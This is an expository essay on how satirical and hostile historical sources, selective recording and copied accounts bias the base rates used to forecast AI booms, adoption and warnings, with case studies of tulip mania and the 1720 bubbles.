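# Hostile and satirical sources as a bias in the historical base rates used to forecast AI

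## Why AI forecasters consult past manias and panics

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with history. Investors who wonder whether spending on data centers will end in a crash look at what happened to the railways and the early internet. Economists who want to know how soon most workplaces will use AI look at how quickly electricity and the personal computer spread. People weighing a warning about AI ask what came of earlier warnings about other machines.

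Forecasters who take the outside view predict from the record of past cases they treat as similar, instead of from the details of the present case. The set of past cases is called a reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is called a base rate. Such a forecast can be no better than the record behind it, and the best-known accounts of the most famous manias come largely from people who opposed or ridiculed what they described.

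### The outside view and its origins

Suppose a town council has approved $10 million for a new library. Its architect estimated the cost from drawings, quotes and a schedule. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details of one project. The outside view is a forecast based on how other buildings turned out. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared final cost with budget for 186 building projects, adjusting for inflation and measuring from the final decision to invest. On average the projects cost 58 percent more than planned, and 28 percent of them overran by more than half. A councillor who knows nothing else about the library should therefore put the chance of a bill above $15 million at roughly 28 percent. The 58 percent average is a little misleading, because with so few projects overrunning by more than half, a small number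 of very bad ones must have raised it a lot.

The idea goes back to a textbook project in Israel in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. About a year in, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest of the work would take. The answers ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others, thought that about 40 percent had never finished, and could not recall one that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke and concedes that the survey behind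 it, one man's memory of a few teams, was unscientific.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky turned the episode's lesson into a method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency. They separated what a forecaster knows about the particular case from what the forecaster knows about outcomes in similar cases, and argued that people neglect the latter even when they have it. This neglect hurts planning. A building opens on time only if no strike, late delivery or freak weather delays it. Each is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards at 5 percent apiece, the chance of at least one occurring is 40 percent.

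Their correction starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the forecaster's own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. In its simplest form:

prediction = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Here r is 0 if past impressions were unrelated to outcomes and 1 if they matched outcomes perfectly. The library's architect expects no overrun, and the class average is 58 percent. If r is 0.3, the council should plan for an overrun of about 41 percent, or a bill of $14.1 million. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had tested it systematically. They also said that the forecaster must know the distribution of outcomes in the class, or be able to assess it "with reasonable confidence."

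Dan Lovallo and Kahneman presented the argument to managers in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned it into a method that Britain's transport ministry adopted in 2004. His paper *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) lays out three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, establish how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects, of which 80 percent had overrun by no more than 32 percent. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore adds 32 percent, which raises the budget for a £100 million road to £132 million. In October 2004, consultants applied the same kind of adjustment to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raising the promoter's estimate from £320 million to £400 million.

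Reference class forecasting suits AI less well than it suits roads. Flyvbjerg grants that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier described forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 as an essentially unique problem, with little or no relevant record to draw on. That problem looks much more like an AI forecast than a library does. Kahneman later advised forecasters to try several reference classes and to think harder if they disagree, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting an Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023).

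### Three questions about AI

Forecasters put at least three different questions to history, and a record that serves for one may be useless for another.

**Will the investment boom crash?** *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, November 30, 2026) gave a base rate after a month of sharp falls in AI shares. Gildea had reviewed nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required physical construction, as AI requires data centers. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea then adjust this base rate for the specifics of AI, much as Kahneman and Tversky recommended. AI resembles the booms that ended in busts in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to it and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction. It differs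 in that it already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service.

Other writers use a single historical comparison. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, compares AI to the American railroad boom. That boom collapsed in September 1873, when Jay Cooke's bank closed while he was financing a second transcontinental line. Within two years, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. This kind of comparison can show how a boom fails, here through borrowed money and a change in foreign capital markets, but it can't be used to estimate how often booms fail.

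**How fast will use spread?** *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares the spread of electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI by counting years from a starting date for each. Between 39 and 45 percent of American adults were using generative AI in years five and six. Household internet access had reached that share by year five, while computer ownership took 22 years and electric service 26. The paper concludes that AI has spread quickly at work, but not without precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT, and finds that AI is spreading faster than either the internet or the personal computer. The choice of starting date probably explains much of the difference, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and a count that has already reached year six must begin earlier.

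Some forecasters doubt that the pace at which past technologies spread can predict AI's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that those who expect rapid change argue that sufficiently capable systems could overcome the obstacles to their own deployment, and that the historical pattern would then stop applying. Yet these forecasters also cite electricity, which took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, to explain why AI's gains are still hard to see in the aggregate figures.

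**How often do alarms about a technology prove right?** In the fall of 2025, the news site Tech Brew asked three scholars of business and technology about AI for *What history tells us about an AI bubble*. All three said that AI was in a bubble, and one, Lee Vinsel, suspected that it was already deflating. To judge such a warning, an investor would want to know how earlier warnings fared, including the many that came to nothing and that nobody had reason to repeat. Judging warnings about lost jobs or physical danger requires the same count, but those warnings are harder to score. Many give no date, so they can never be marked wrong. Others lead people to take precautions that prevent the harm, which makes the warnings look mistaken.

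### The episodes

A few episodes recur in these comparisons, which belong to a long tradition. The economist Randall Morck notes that Charles Kindleberger, in his 1978 book, described an irregular cycle of manias, panics and crashes in four centuries of financial history.

Tulip mania took place in the Dutch Republic between 1634 and 1637. Bulb prices rose, most steeply in the last winter, when traders bought and sold bulbs that were still in the ground. In early February 1637, people stopped buying and the trade collapsed.

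The Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of 1719 to 1720 grew out of schemes to turn government debt into company shares. In Paris, the Scottish financier John Law ran a company that held France's colonial trade and took over much of the royal debt. Its shares soared in 1719 and collapsed in 1720. In London, South Sea Company stock rose from under £130 in January 1720 to nearly £1,000 that summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year.

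During the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, promoters floated hundreds of railway companies. Share prices peaked in 1845, and construction continued for several years after that. According to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*, investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of British GDP between 1844 and 1847 and then fell by half. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, found the episode similar enough to AI to describe it in full before revealing that the subject was railways.

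The dot-com boom ran from the late 1990s to 2002. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, dates its acceleration to August 9, 1995, when the browser company Netscape went public and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at 1,005. The index peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and had fallen nearly 77 percent, to 1,185, by September 23, 2002.

### Who told the stories

Most people know these episodes through their critics. Dutch pamphleteers were mocking the tulip traders within weeks of the collapse, and engravers mocked the speculators of 1720. In 1841 the Scottish journalist Charles Mackay gathered the tulips, Law's company and the South Sea into *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, which is still in print. William Aytoun's story "The Glenmutchkin Railway" (1845) satirised the railways through two idlers who float a Scottish line to fleece the public, and in March 1847 a London newspaper,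 the *Era*, looked forward to seeing a lawyer hanging from every lamp-post in Oxford Street. Such accounts are hostile sources, meaning that their writers opposed, mocked or competed with the people they describe. Their influence has lasted, and Goldfarb and Kirsch trace the idea that naive investors feed bubbles at least as far back as Mackay.

Two faults can follow, and one concerns which cases people remember. Goldfarb and Kirsch examine an example from the early history of electric light. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and the rivals that followed, the shares hardly traded, and no bubble formed. In London, where small investors could buy in easily, companies formed to exploit the same lamps became part of a speculative boom in the spring of 1882, and in mid-May the main one lost £600,000 of its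 market value in three days. A historian of manias has reason to write about London but not about Cleveland, and if booms that end badly are more likely to be recorded than booms that end quietly, crashes will look more common than they were.

Scholars as well as satirists have made this mistake. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no earlier study that systematically compared speculative episodes with occasions when speculation could have broken out but didn't. They liken the usual approach to studying the diets of champion racehorses without checking what the losing horses ate.

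The other fault is in how people describe a case once it is in the record. The Railway Mania ruined many shareholders, and a forecaster who relies on their complaints, or on jokes at their expense, will record it as a failure. Yet the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, one of the scholars Tech Brew consulted, points out that railway traffic kept growing after the collapse, and The Economist credits the mania with building the backbone of England's rail network. The mania therefore counts as a crash when forecasting whether AI shares will crash, but as a success when forecasting whether people will keep using AI afterward.

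Selective memory and distorted description need different remedies. A forecaster can deal with selective memory only by listing booms without regard to how they ended. Distorted description calls for better evidence about each case, such as contracts, prices and company accounts. But a forecaster with a perfect archive on tulip mania would still learn nothing from it about the booms that nobody wrote up.

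A hostile view can still be correct. Before the crash of 1873, as Ahamed recounts, the Rothschilds refused to underwrite American railroad bonds without a guarantee from the US government, and events proved them right. Some flawed records make the past look better than it was. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, included every transport project for which he could obtain data, 258 of them in 20 countries, and found that nine in ten had overrun. This method doesn't favor projects that make a good story, but it leaves out those whose accounts nobody kept. Flyvbjerg and colleagues likewise say that the true overruns may well be larger than those in their newer data, the source of the building figures, because organizations that keep good records and agree to share them tend to be better managed than most.

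## How selective and hostile records distort a base rate

A record of past booms gives a biased base rate for crashes when crashes and quiet endings have different chances of being recorded. Random gaps don't cause this bias. If fires destroyed half of all the accounts at random, crashes would still make up about the same share of those that remained, and a forecaster would just have fewer cases.

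### The selection formula

Let p be the share of booms that crash. Suppose writers record a crash with chance s1 and a quiet ending with chance s0. Out of N booms, Np crash and N(1 − p) end quietly, so the record holds about N·p·s1 crashes and N·(1 − p)·s0 quiet endings. Dividing the recorded crashes by all recorded booms removes N:

recorded crash rate = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

Suppose 10% of booms crash (p = 0.10), and writers record 90% of the crashes (s1 = 0.9) but only 10% of the quiet endings (s0 = 0.1). Of 1,000 booms, 100 crash and 900 end quietly, and writers record 90 of each. Anyone who estimates the crash rate from these records will get 50% instead of the true 10%, even though every account is accurate.

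The same result is simpler in odds, meaning the number of crashes for each quiet ending:

recorded odds = true odds × (s1 / s0)

The fraction s1/s0 is the recording ratio. In the example it is 9, which turns true odds of 1 to 9 into recorded odds of 1 to 1. A forecaster who knows the ratio can recover the true odds by dividing the recorded odds by it. A ratio of 1 does not distort the odds, even if writers recorded very few booms of either kind, and a ratio below 1 makes crashes look rarer than they were.

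| True crash rate | Recorded rate, ratio 0.5 | Recorded rate, ratio 3 | Recorded rate, ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 18% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% | 90% |

Nobody can work out from the record alone how much more likely crashes are to be recorded than quiet endings. A record of 90 crashes and 90 quiet endings fits a true crash rate of 10 percent if crashes are nine times as likely to be recorded, but it fits a true rate of 50 percent equally well if both are equally likely to be recorded. Telling these apart requires a second list that includes cases regardless of outcome.

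Medicine has such a list because companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must register their trials in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency's files include the failures. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) traced 105 antidepressant trials from those files into the journals. The FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, which gives s1 = 0.98, s0 = 0.48 and a recording ratio of about 2. Nearly even odds of success therefore became about 2 to 1 in the journals, which raised the apparent success rate from 50 to 68 percent. The formula must fit these figures because the ratio comes from the same counts, but the case shows that a ratio of 2 can arise even in a regulated field.

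Ten of the 25 published negative trials were also reported as positive, because unfavorable outcomes were left out or secondary ones were promoted. This raised the apparent success rate to 81 percent. The selection formula doesn't account for this error, because it assumes that each recorded case is labeled correctly.

A forecaster also cannot apply a ratio from one period to another. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, counted how often negative trials were published with a result that matched the FDA's. The share was 11 percent for drugs approved between 1987 and 2002, and 47 percent for those approved between 2008 and 2013. If recording habits can change that much in about two decades, a ratio estimated for the pamphlets of 1720 would be of little use for the financial press of 2000.

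Choosing cases by their outcome isn't always a mistake. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war, and recommends collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. With equal numbers of each, half the sample would be at war, against a true share of a third of one percent. The recording ratio would be about 290, but this would do no harm because the researchers know the true share and can correct for it. Historians of manias have also tended to select cases by outcome, but they lack a full list of comparable episodes that didn't become manias, which they would need to calculate the true share.

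### Exaggerated severity

A forecaster needs to know how often crashes happen and how severe they are, and a record can be accurate about one but not the other.

The humorist Will Rogers was in New York for the crash of October 24, 1929, and wrote that people had to stand in line for a window to jump out of. The comedian Eddie Cantor was soon joking that hotel clerks asked guests whether they wanted a room for sleeping or for jumping. Slate reports that by mid-November New York's chief medical examiner had announced that the city had seen fewer suicides in the four weeks from October 15 than in the same weeks of 1928. McNally, in *The Crash is 90*, cites the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's finding that October and November had some of the year's lowest suicide figures nationally. The national rate did rise over the next few years, from 17.0 per 100,000 people in 1929 to 21.3 in 1932, according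 to Galbraith's figures, which Klein quotes in an article for History.com. Galbraith suspected that people misremembered some of the later deaths as having happened during the crash. A forecaster who believed the jokes would blame a few weeks of falling share prices for suicides that came with years of depression.

Severity can also look too high when every account is accurate. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) compared civil disorders reported by newspapers across the United States in 1968 and 1969 with those reported in the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. Together, the two papers covered fewer than half of the disorders, and a disorder's intensity was one factor in whether they covered it. If editors prefer the worst riots, the average damage across riots in the national papers will be too high. The same bias presumably affects averages for crashes.

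Errors in frequency and severity multiply. Suppose one boom in ten ends in a crash and the average crash cuts prices by 40 percent. The expected loss from crashes is then 4 percent. If a forecaster instead estimates from the record that half of booms end in a crash and that the average fall is 80 percent, the expected loss becomes 40 percent. The frequency is five times too high and the severity is twice too high, so the expected loss is ten times too high.

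### Defining the class by its outcome

*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), a study of a century of stock markets, describes bubbles as "booms that went bad." If historians call a boom a bubble only after it bursts, the crash rate on their list will be 100 percent whatever markets do. In the formula, s0 is then zero. No correction can recover the true rate from such a list, because it contains no booms that ended quietly to scale up.

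Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, show how much the label "bubble" depends on hindsight. In 1602 their price doubled while their yield fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. An observer in 1603 could reasonably have called this a bubble and sold, but the price didn't fall back to its earlier level until 1683. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) notes that historical accounts typically start from bubbles that burst. It gives the example of American health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65 percent a year on average for three more years.

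Economic theorists use "bubble" differently, to mean a price far above what an asset's future income justifies. Such a bubble need not burst, but identifying one requires a judgment about future income that people at the time will dispute. Studies that count booms avoid this problem by starting from run-ups, which are large price rises over a fixed period, regardless of what followed.

Hindsight can still bias the list when researchers clean it up. In the data of Greenwood and colleagues, four industries, including computer software and computer hardware, had separate run-ups in the late 1990s. The researchers did not merge them into one dot-com episode, though that would look sensible today, because an investor in 1999 could not have known where the episode began and ended.

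### Copied accounts

If ten books report that a mania ruined thousands of families, but the claim in nine of them comes from the tenth, the forecaster has only one independent source. Source descent is the chain by which later accounts copy earlier ones, and a formula for effective sample size shows how much this copying reduces the evidence.

Suppose n accounts each give a figure for the number of families ruined. Each figure contains an error with variance σ², and the errors in any two accounts have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each account, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

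variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent accounts the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size is therefore the number of independent accounts that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten retellings with ρ = 0.9 count as 10 / 9.1, or about 1.1 independent witnesses. A hundred would count as only 1.11, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. One independent source of equal quality, such as a ledger that none of the storytellers had seen, would add one full witness.

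Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limits on how much dependent sources can tell us "tend to be remarkably low." Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models that classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a formula Kohli credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. Historians can also agree and be wrong when their errors are correlated.

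Agreement between sources is a reason to discount them only if their errors are correlated. Two eyewitnesses who agree because both saw the same auction are good evidence. Manuscript scholars have long looked for shared mistakes to tell copyists from witnesses, since two scribes are unlikely to invent the same odd misreading independently. Shared pictures can also reveal copying. Goetzmann points out that Charles Mackay's book used illustrations redrawn from *The Great Mirror of Folly*, a Dutch collection of satires on the speculation of 1720.

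Effective sample size accounts only for random error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same formula on the stated condition that each judge's errors average zero. A hostile source breaks this condition. If the original pamphleteer doubled the losses and everyone else copied the figure, the average will be double the truth whether there are ten retellings or ten thousand. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that averaging removes noise but leaves whatever bias the judges share.

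### Pooling unlike cases

Even a complete and accurate record can give a misleading base rate if its cases differ too much. Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance of a crash was 20 percent for US industries that had beaten the market by 50 percent over two years, and 80 percent for those that had beaten it by 150 percent. A class with 80 of the smaller run-ups and 20 of the larger would contain 32 crashes, and the pooled rate of 32 percent would be too high for the smaller run-ups and far too low for the larger. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate would be 50 percent, though the risk to any given industry would be the same. Selective recording makes this worse, because writers who prefer spectacular booms increase the share of larger run-ups in the record.

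Goetzmann faced a similar problem. Markets that doubled within a calendar year were mostly emerging ones, along with Germany and Japan before and after the Second World War. The cases that then crashed included Germany in 1940 and Argentina in 1979, which are poor comparisons for American technology shares. He therefore also counted markets that doubled over three years, a looser test that includes the United States in 1928 and 1997.

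Splitting a reference class into groups that match AI more closely leaves fewer cases in each group. Greenwood and colleagues found only 40 price run-ups in US industries since 1928, and those from the same boom are not independent. A forecaster who wants only cases that closely resemble AI may end up counting the dot-com boom four times.

### Whom the source attacks

It would be too simple to say that hostile sources make the past look worse. The direction of the bias depends on their target.

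Satirists who mock speculators write about fools and ruined fortunes, and a boom that ends quietly gives them little material. Their work therefore pushes the recording ratio for crashes above 1. It also inflates the apparent rate of folly, because a writer making fun of buyers has little reason to explain why they bought. *The Great Mirror of Folly* was meant to preserve the memory of foolish speculation, but Goetzmann and his co-authors have argued that investors in 1720 saw real prospects, including Atlantic trade and new forms of marine insurance.

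Mockery of people who raise alarms has the opposite effect, making danger look less likely than it is. Suppose that of 100 warnings about new machines, 60 prove false and 40 prove right. If writers who mock the worried record 60 percent of the false alarms but only 20 percent of the sound warnings, the record will hold 36 false alarms and 8 sound warnings, and the false-alarm rate will appear to be 82 percent instead of 60. A forecaster who relied on satires of speculators and worriers would be too gloomy about share prices and too relaxed about physical risk.

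The target alone doesn't determine how a record is biased. After a disaster, people look for someone who predicted it, which helps sound warnings get recorded and biases the record in the opposite direction. The antidepressant trials show that friendly sources are biased too, since drug companies gain by publishing successes. But researchers without that financial motive also leave results unpublished. De Vries and colleagues report that 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health remained unpublished, and that the treatments did markedly worse in these than in the published trials. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the recording ratio for each kind of record, and can't assume it is 1 just because nobody had a motive to slant the record.

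### Estimating what was lost

Scholars can sometimes estimate how much of a record has disappeared. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) did this for medieval tales of knights and heroes in six languages, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. It treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting.

The method relies on the rarest works. If many works survive in a single copy and few in two, then a good many others have probably dropped to none. For a large collection the estimate is very nearly:

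lost works = (works with one copy)² / (2 × works with two copies)

The researchers had 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 works in one copy and 143 in two. The formula gives about 372 lost works, so the original total was about 1,170, and 68 percent of them survive. An extension of the method suggests that only 9 percent of the manuscripts survive. The survival rate for works ranged from 39 percent in English to 81 percent in Irish.

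The researchers state that these figures hold only if sightings are independent and scholars can tell one work from another. The estimate of losses is close to the truth if the lost works were about as likely to turn up as those known from one copy. Otherwise it is a minimum. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the method ignores time, since scribes kept copying manuscripts for centuries while others were being lost. They simulated both processes and put the survival of French chivalric works at 40 to 50 percent, not far below the earlier estimate of 54 percent. Yet when they tried the ecologists' formula on their simulated texts, it overstated survival by a factor of two. The formula may do better on real manuscripts, because copies were spread across works differently in the simulation than in real libraries, but the test shows how much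 the formula's accuracy depends on that spread.

Applying the method to manias would mean treating each boom as a species and each account of it as a sighting. Source descent, where one account is copied from another, would then make the estimate of lost booms much too low. Suppose 12 booms are known from one witness each and 6 from two. The formula gives an estimate of 12 more that have been lost. If a popular historian then copies six of the single-witness stories into a new book, a careless count finds 6 booms with one account and 12 with two. The estimate of lost booms falls to 1.5, so the record looks almost complete even though the book added no new evidence.

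Even with copies removed, the formula can't count booms that nobody could have recorded, and the quiet booms that a forecaster most needs may have had almost no chance of attracting a chronicler. The formula also estimates how many booms are missing but not how they ended, so a researcher would have to run it separately on crashes and on quiet endings to get a recording ratio. Each run would give only an upper limit on the share of cases that survives in the records, and dividing one upper limit by the other doesn't limit the ratio of the true shares.

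Published prices are a better substitute for the FDA's files because compilers issued them before anyone knew how a boom would end. Goetzmann used share indexes that the League of Nations had maintained from 1919, and included markets that war or revolution later closed. Tracing today's markets backward would have left those out.

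## How satire of 1637 and 1720 became standard history

The popular history of tulip mania comes largely from three pamphlets that Adriaen Roman printed in Haarlem in 1637. Each is a dialogue between Waermondt ("True-mouth") and Gaergoedt ("Greedy-goods") about the rise and fall of Flora, the goddess of flowers. Waermondt questions Gaergoedt about his dealing in tulip bulbs. The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, a bibliography of early Dutch printing, lists Roman as both writer and printer of the first dialogue, though it isn't certain that he wrote it.

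Gaergoedt says he used to drink in the evenings with friends who were interested first in dogs and cocks, then in pigeons, then in canaries and finally in flowers. The flower trade was slow for two or three years, then grew so intense that, looking back, he can only call it a frenzy. Sautyn Kluit (1866) quotes this speech in *De tulpen- en hyacinten-handel* and thinks the author wrote it with tradesmen in mind, to show how absurd it was for a craftsman to get involved.

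In a note before the third dialogue, the author claimed to have written down only what he had learned from trustworthy people or people with experience of the trade. He then asked readers to forgive him where he went too far, but he didn't mark those passages. He said he wanted to expose the foolish delusions of the time, not to mock anyone in particular.

Other satirists had started before prices fell. The same catalogue lists *Clare ontdeckingh der dwaesheydt* ("Clear Exposure of the Folly"), a verse satire on the tulip traders that came out at Hoorn in 1636 and had already reached a second, enlarged impression. Its title page showed a golden calf on an altar. The author would presumably have condemned the trade even if prices had held. Songs, a mock letter of consolation and a satirical print followed the crash. The print shows traders weighing bulbs inside an inn shaped like a fool's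 cap. Outside, a disappointed crowd whips Flora, and the Devil holds the traders' contracts on a string.

### How the story traveled

An Amsterdam publisher reprinted the dialogues in 1643. Lieuwe van Aitzema covered the tulip trade in a chronicle of Dutch affairs in 1669, and Sautyn Kluit found nothing in his account that wasn't already in the first and third dialogues. The botanist Abraham Munting, who wrote in the early 1670s, was alive during the trade, but he was born in 1626 and knew it only as a child, from a distance. Goldgar's *Tulipmania* (2007), a history based on Dutch archives, shows that he drew chiefly on Aitzema and the dialogues, often copying them verbatim. He also had a few reports of his own, presumably including one about his father, who sold a bulb for 7,000 florins and had to settle for 700.

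Munting was in turn the chief source for Johann Beckmann, a professor at Göttingen who included tulips in a history of inventions in 1786. Beckmann thought the buyers didn't want flowers, so people were wrong to laugh at them for overvaluing flowers. A nobleman might agree to pay 1,000 florins for a bulb in six months' time. If the bulb is then worth 1,500 florins, the seller pays him 500. If it is worth 800, he pays the seller 200. No bulb changes hands either way. Beckmann wanted to use the tulip trade to explain stock-jobbing, a contemptuous name for speculating in shares. He probably overstated his case, since Goldgar found that some buyers were serious collectors, but he at least gave the traders an understandable motive.

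In 1841, Charles Mackay took most of his tulip material from Beckmann. Beckmann had described the tulip traders as gamblers, but Mackay, whose book was about the madness of crowds, described them as people who had lost their senses. A few years later, as a newspaper editor, Mackay supported railway investment.

Sautyn Kluit dismissed nearly everyone who had written about the trade after 1637 as a compiler or a copyist. Goldgar similarly concluded that the modern story rests on "one or two contemporary pieces of propaganda and a prodigious amount of plagiarism." Unlike Goldgar, Sautyn Kluit considered the dialogues trustworthy historical documents despite their form.

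### The sailor's breakfast

In the best-known story about tulip mania, a sailor ate a precious bulb because he thought it was an onion. Beckmann told it in three sentences. Mackay expanded it in his chapter *The Tulipomania* and moved it to a different time.

| | Beckmann | Mackay |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Undated, among stories about flower lovers who paid high prices outside the speculative trade | When the "folly was at its maximum" |
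| Why the sailor was there | He had brought the merchant some goods | He had brought news of a valuable cargo from the Levant |
| What he ate | Several valuable bulbs of no named variety | One Semper Augustus, worth 3,000 florins |
| What happened next | Nothing further | A search, his capture on a coil of ropes and some months in prison |
| Origin of the story | The time when one Johann Balthasar Schupp was in Holland | Blainville's *Travels* |

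The last row shows how Mackay handled his sources. Beckmann cites Blainville at the end of his next story, about an Englishman who pocketed two tulips and had to pay for them. Mackay seems to have attached the footnote to the wrong anecdote. He embellished the Englishman's story too, having him use a penknife to dissect a bulb worth 4,000 florins.

Mackay's date also makes the sailor's story hard to believe. Growers planted bulbs in September and dug them up in June, and prices peaked in the winter between. The story puts a Semper Augustus on a merchant's counter at the height of the mania, when it should have been underground.

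Small errors of this kind appear throughout the chapter. Beckmann gives the price of one bulb as 1,620 florins, but Mackay gives 1,260. Mackay also says Munting wrote a thousand-page folio on tulip mania. The folio was about plants in general, and Beckmann's reference to its page 907 may have misled Mackay. The passage on tulips in another of Munting's plant books is seven pages long.

Other changes affect what a reader would conclude about the trade. Many accounts list goods, including wheat, oxen, cheese and a bed, that were together worth as much as one bulb of the Viceroy variety. Goldgar notes that some writers turned this comparison into an actual payment. Beckmann wrote that the parties had agreed to deliver the goods, and Mackay wrote that they had delivered them. The list's appearances in Munting, Beckmann and Mackay count as only one source, and the list may originally have been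 meant only to show how much money 2,500 florins was.

The claim that chimney sweeps traded tulips spread in a similar way. Beckmann wrote that everyone traded, from noblemen to turf-diggers, chimney sweeps, maidservants and women who sold old clothes. Mackay kept nearly the whole list but dropped the turf-diggers. Yet Goldgar (2018), in an article also titled *Tulipmania*, points out that the dialogues concern master craftsmen with journeymen and substantial workshops. The satirist was objecting to tradesmen of some means dealing in bulbs, and later writers changed this into a market full of poor people.

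The reported damage grew even more. In Beckmann's version, sellers give up their lawsuits and accept a small profit. In Mackay's, merchants are "reduced almost to beggary" and Dutch commerce suffers a shock that lasts many years. By 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel was describing a prolonged depression that spared nobody. In the archives, Goldgar found hardly any bankruptcies that tulips could explain. The economic damage is the part of the story with the weakest support, but it would matter most to a forecaster who wants to know how much a crash harms the wider economy.

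People also retell an old crash when a new boom worries them, so a famous disaster can enter the record again every few decades. A Haarlem printer reissued the dialogues in 1734, when people were speculating in hyacinths. In the 1840s, an editor of the English translation of Beckmann added a note on how well his remarks applied to the recent mania for railway shares. In 1913, Ernst Krelage, a leading bulb grower, complained that people had written more than enough about tulip mania. According to Goldgar, he was afraid that talk of a new craze for gladioli would hurt his business.

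### The satires of 1720

*The Great Mirror of Folly*, the Dutch collection that supplied pictures for Mackay's book, is both a satire and an archive. According to its title page, it contains the terms of the companies that promoters floated in the Netherlands in 1720, including some that provincial governments rejected, along with prints, comedies and poems ridiculing the speculation. The company terms were useful evidence of what investors had been offered, but the pictures were easier to reuse.

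By 1720, English writers had a tradition of mocking the stock market. The historian Mitchell points to Daniel Defoe, who complained in 1697 about schemes that tricked the naive, and to the satirist Ned Ward, who published a poem on stock-jobbers in 1700. In 1720 Ward wrote a ballad about a nation whose riches were scraps of paper. In William Hogarth's print *The South Sea Scheme* (about 1721), a clergyman, a prostitute and a Scotsman ride on a financial wheel of fortune while Self-Interest breaks Honesty on another wheel, according to the University of Nottingham's exhibition *Going bust!* (2011). In a corner, the Devil cuts pieces off Fortune and throws them to the crowd.

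Clowes (2025), in *‘The Devil’s Interlude’ in the South Sea Bubble*, treats references to the Devil as evidence of what people believed. Economics barely existed as a subject in 1720, and people who were sure they had been cheated couldn't say how. Many described the crash as a plot to ruin the nation by tempting it into greed. Clowes argues that twentieth-century historians treated talk of sudden madness as if it explained what had happened in the market. Clowes also criticizes the economic historians who reacted by ignoring the satires, because this leaves unexplained why the idea of a mania appealed to so many people.

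### The company with a secret purpose

Mackay's most famous story of 1720 is about a company known only as "an undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is." A stranger offers 5,000 shares of £100 each, asks for a deposit of £2 a share and promises £100 a year per share. He opens an office in Cornhill at nine in the morning. By three in the afternoon he has taken deposits on 1,000 shares, and that evening he leaves for the Continent with £2,000. Mackay claimed that scores of credible witnesses vouched for the story.

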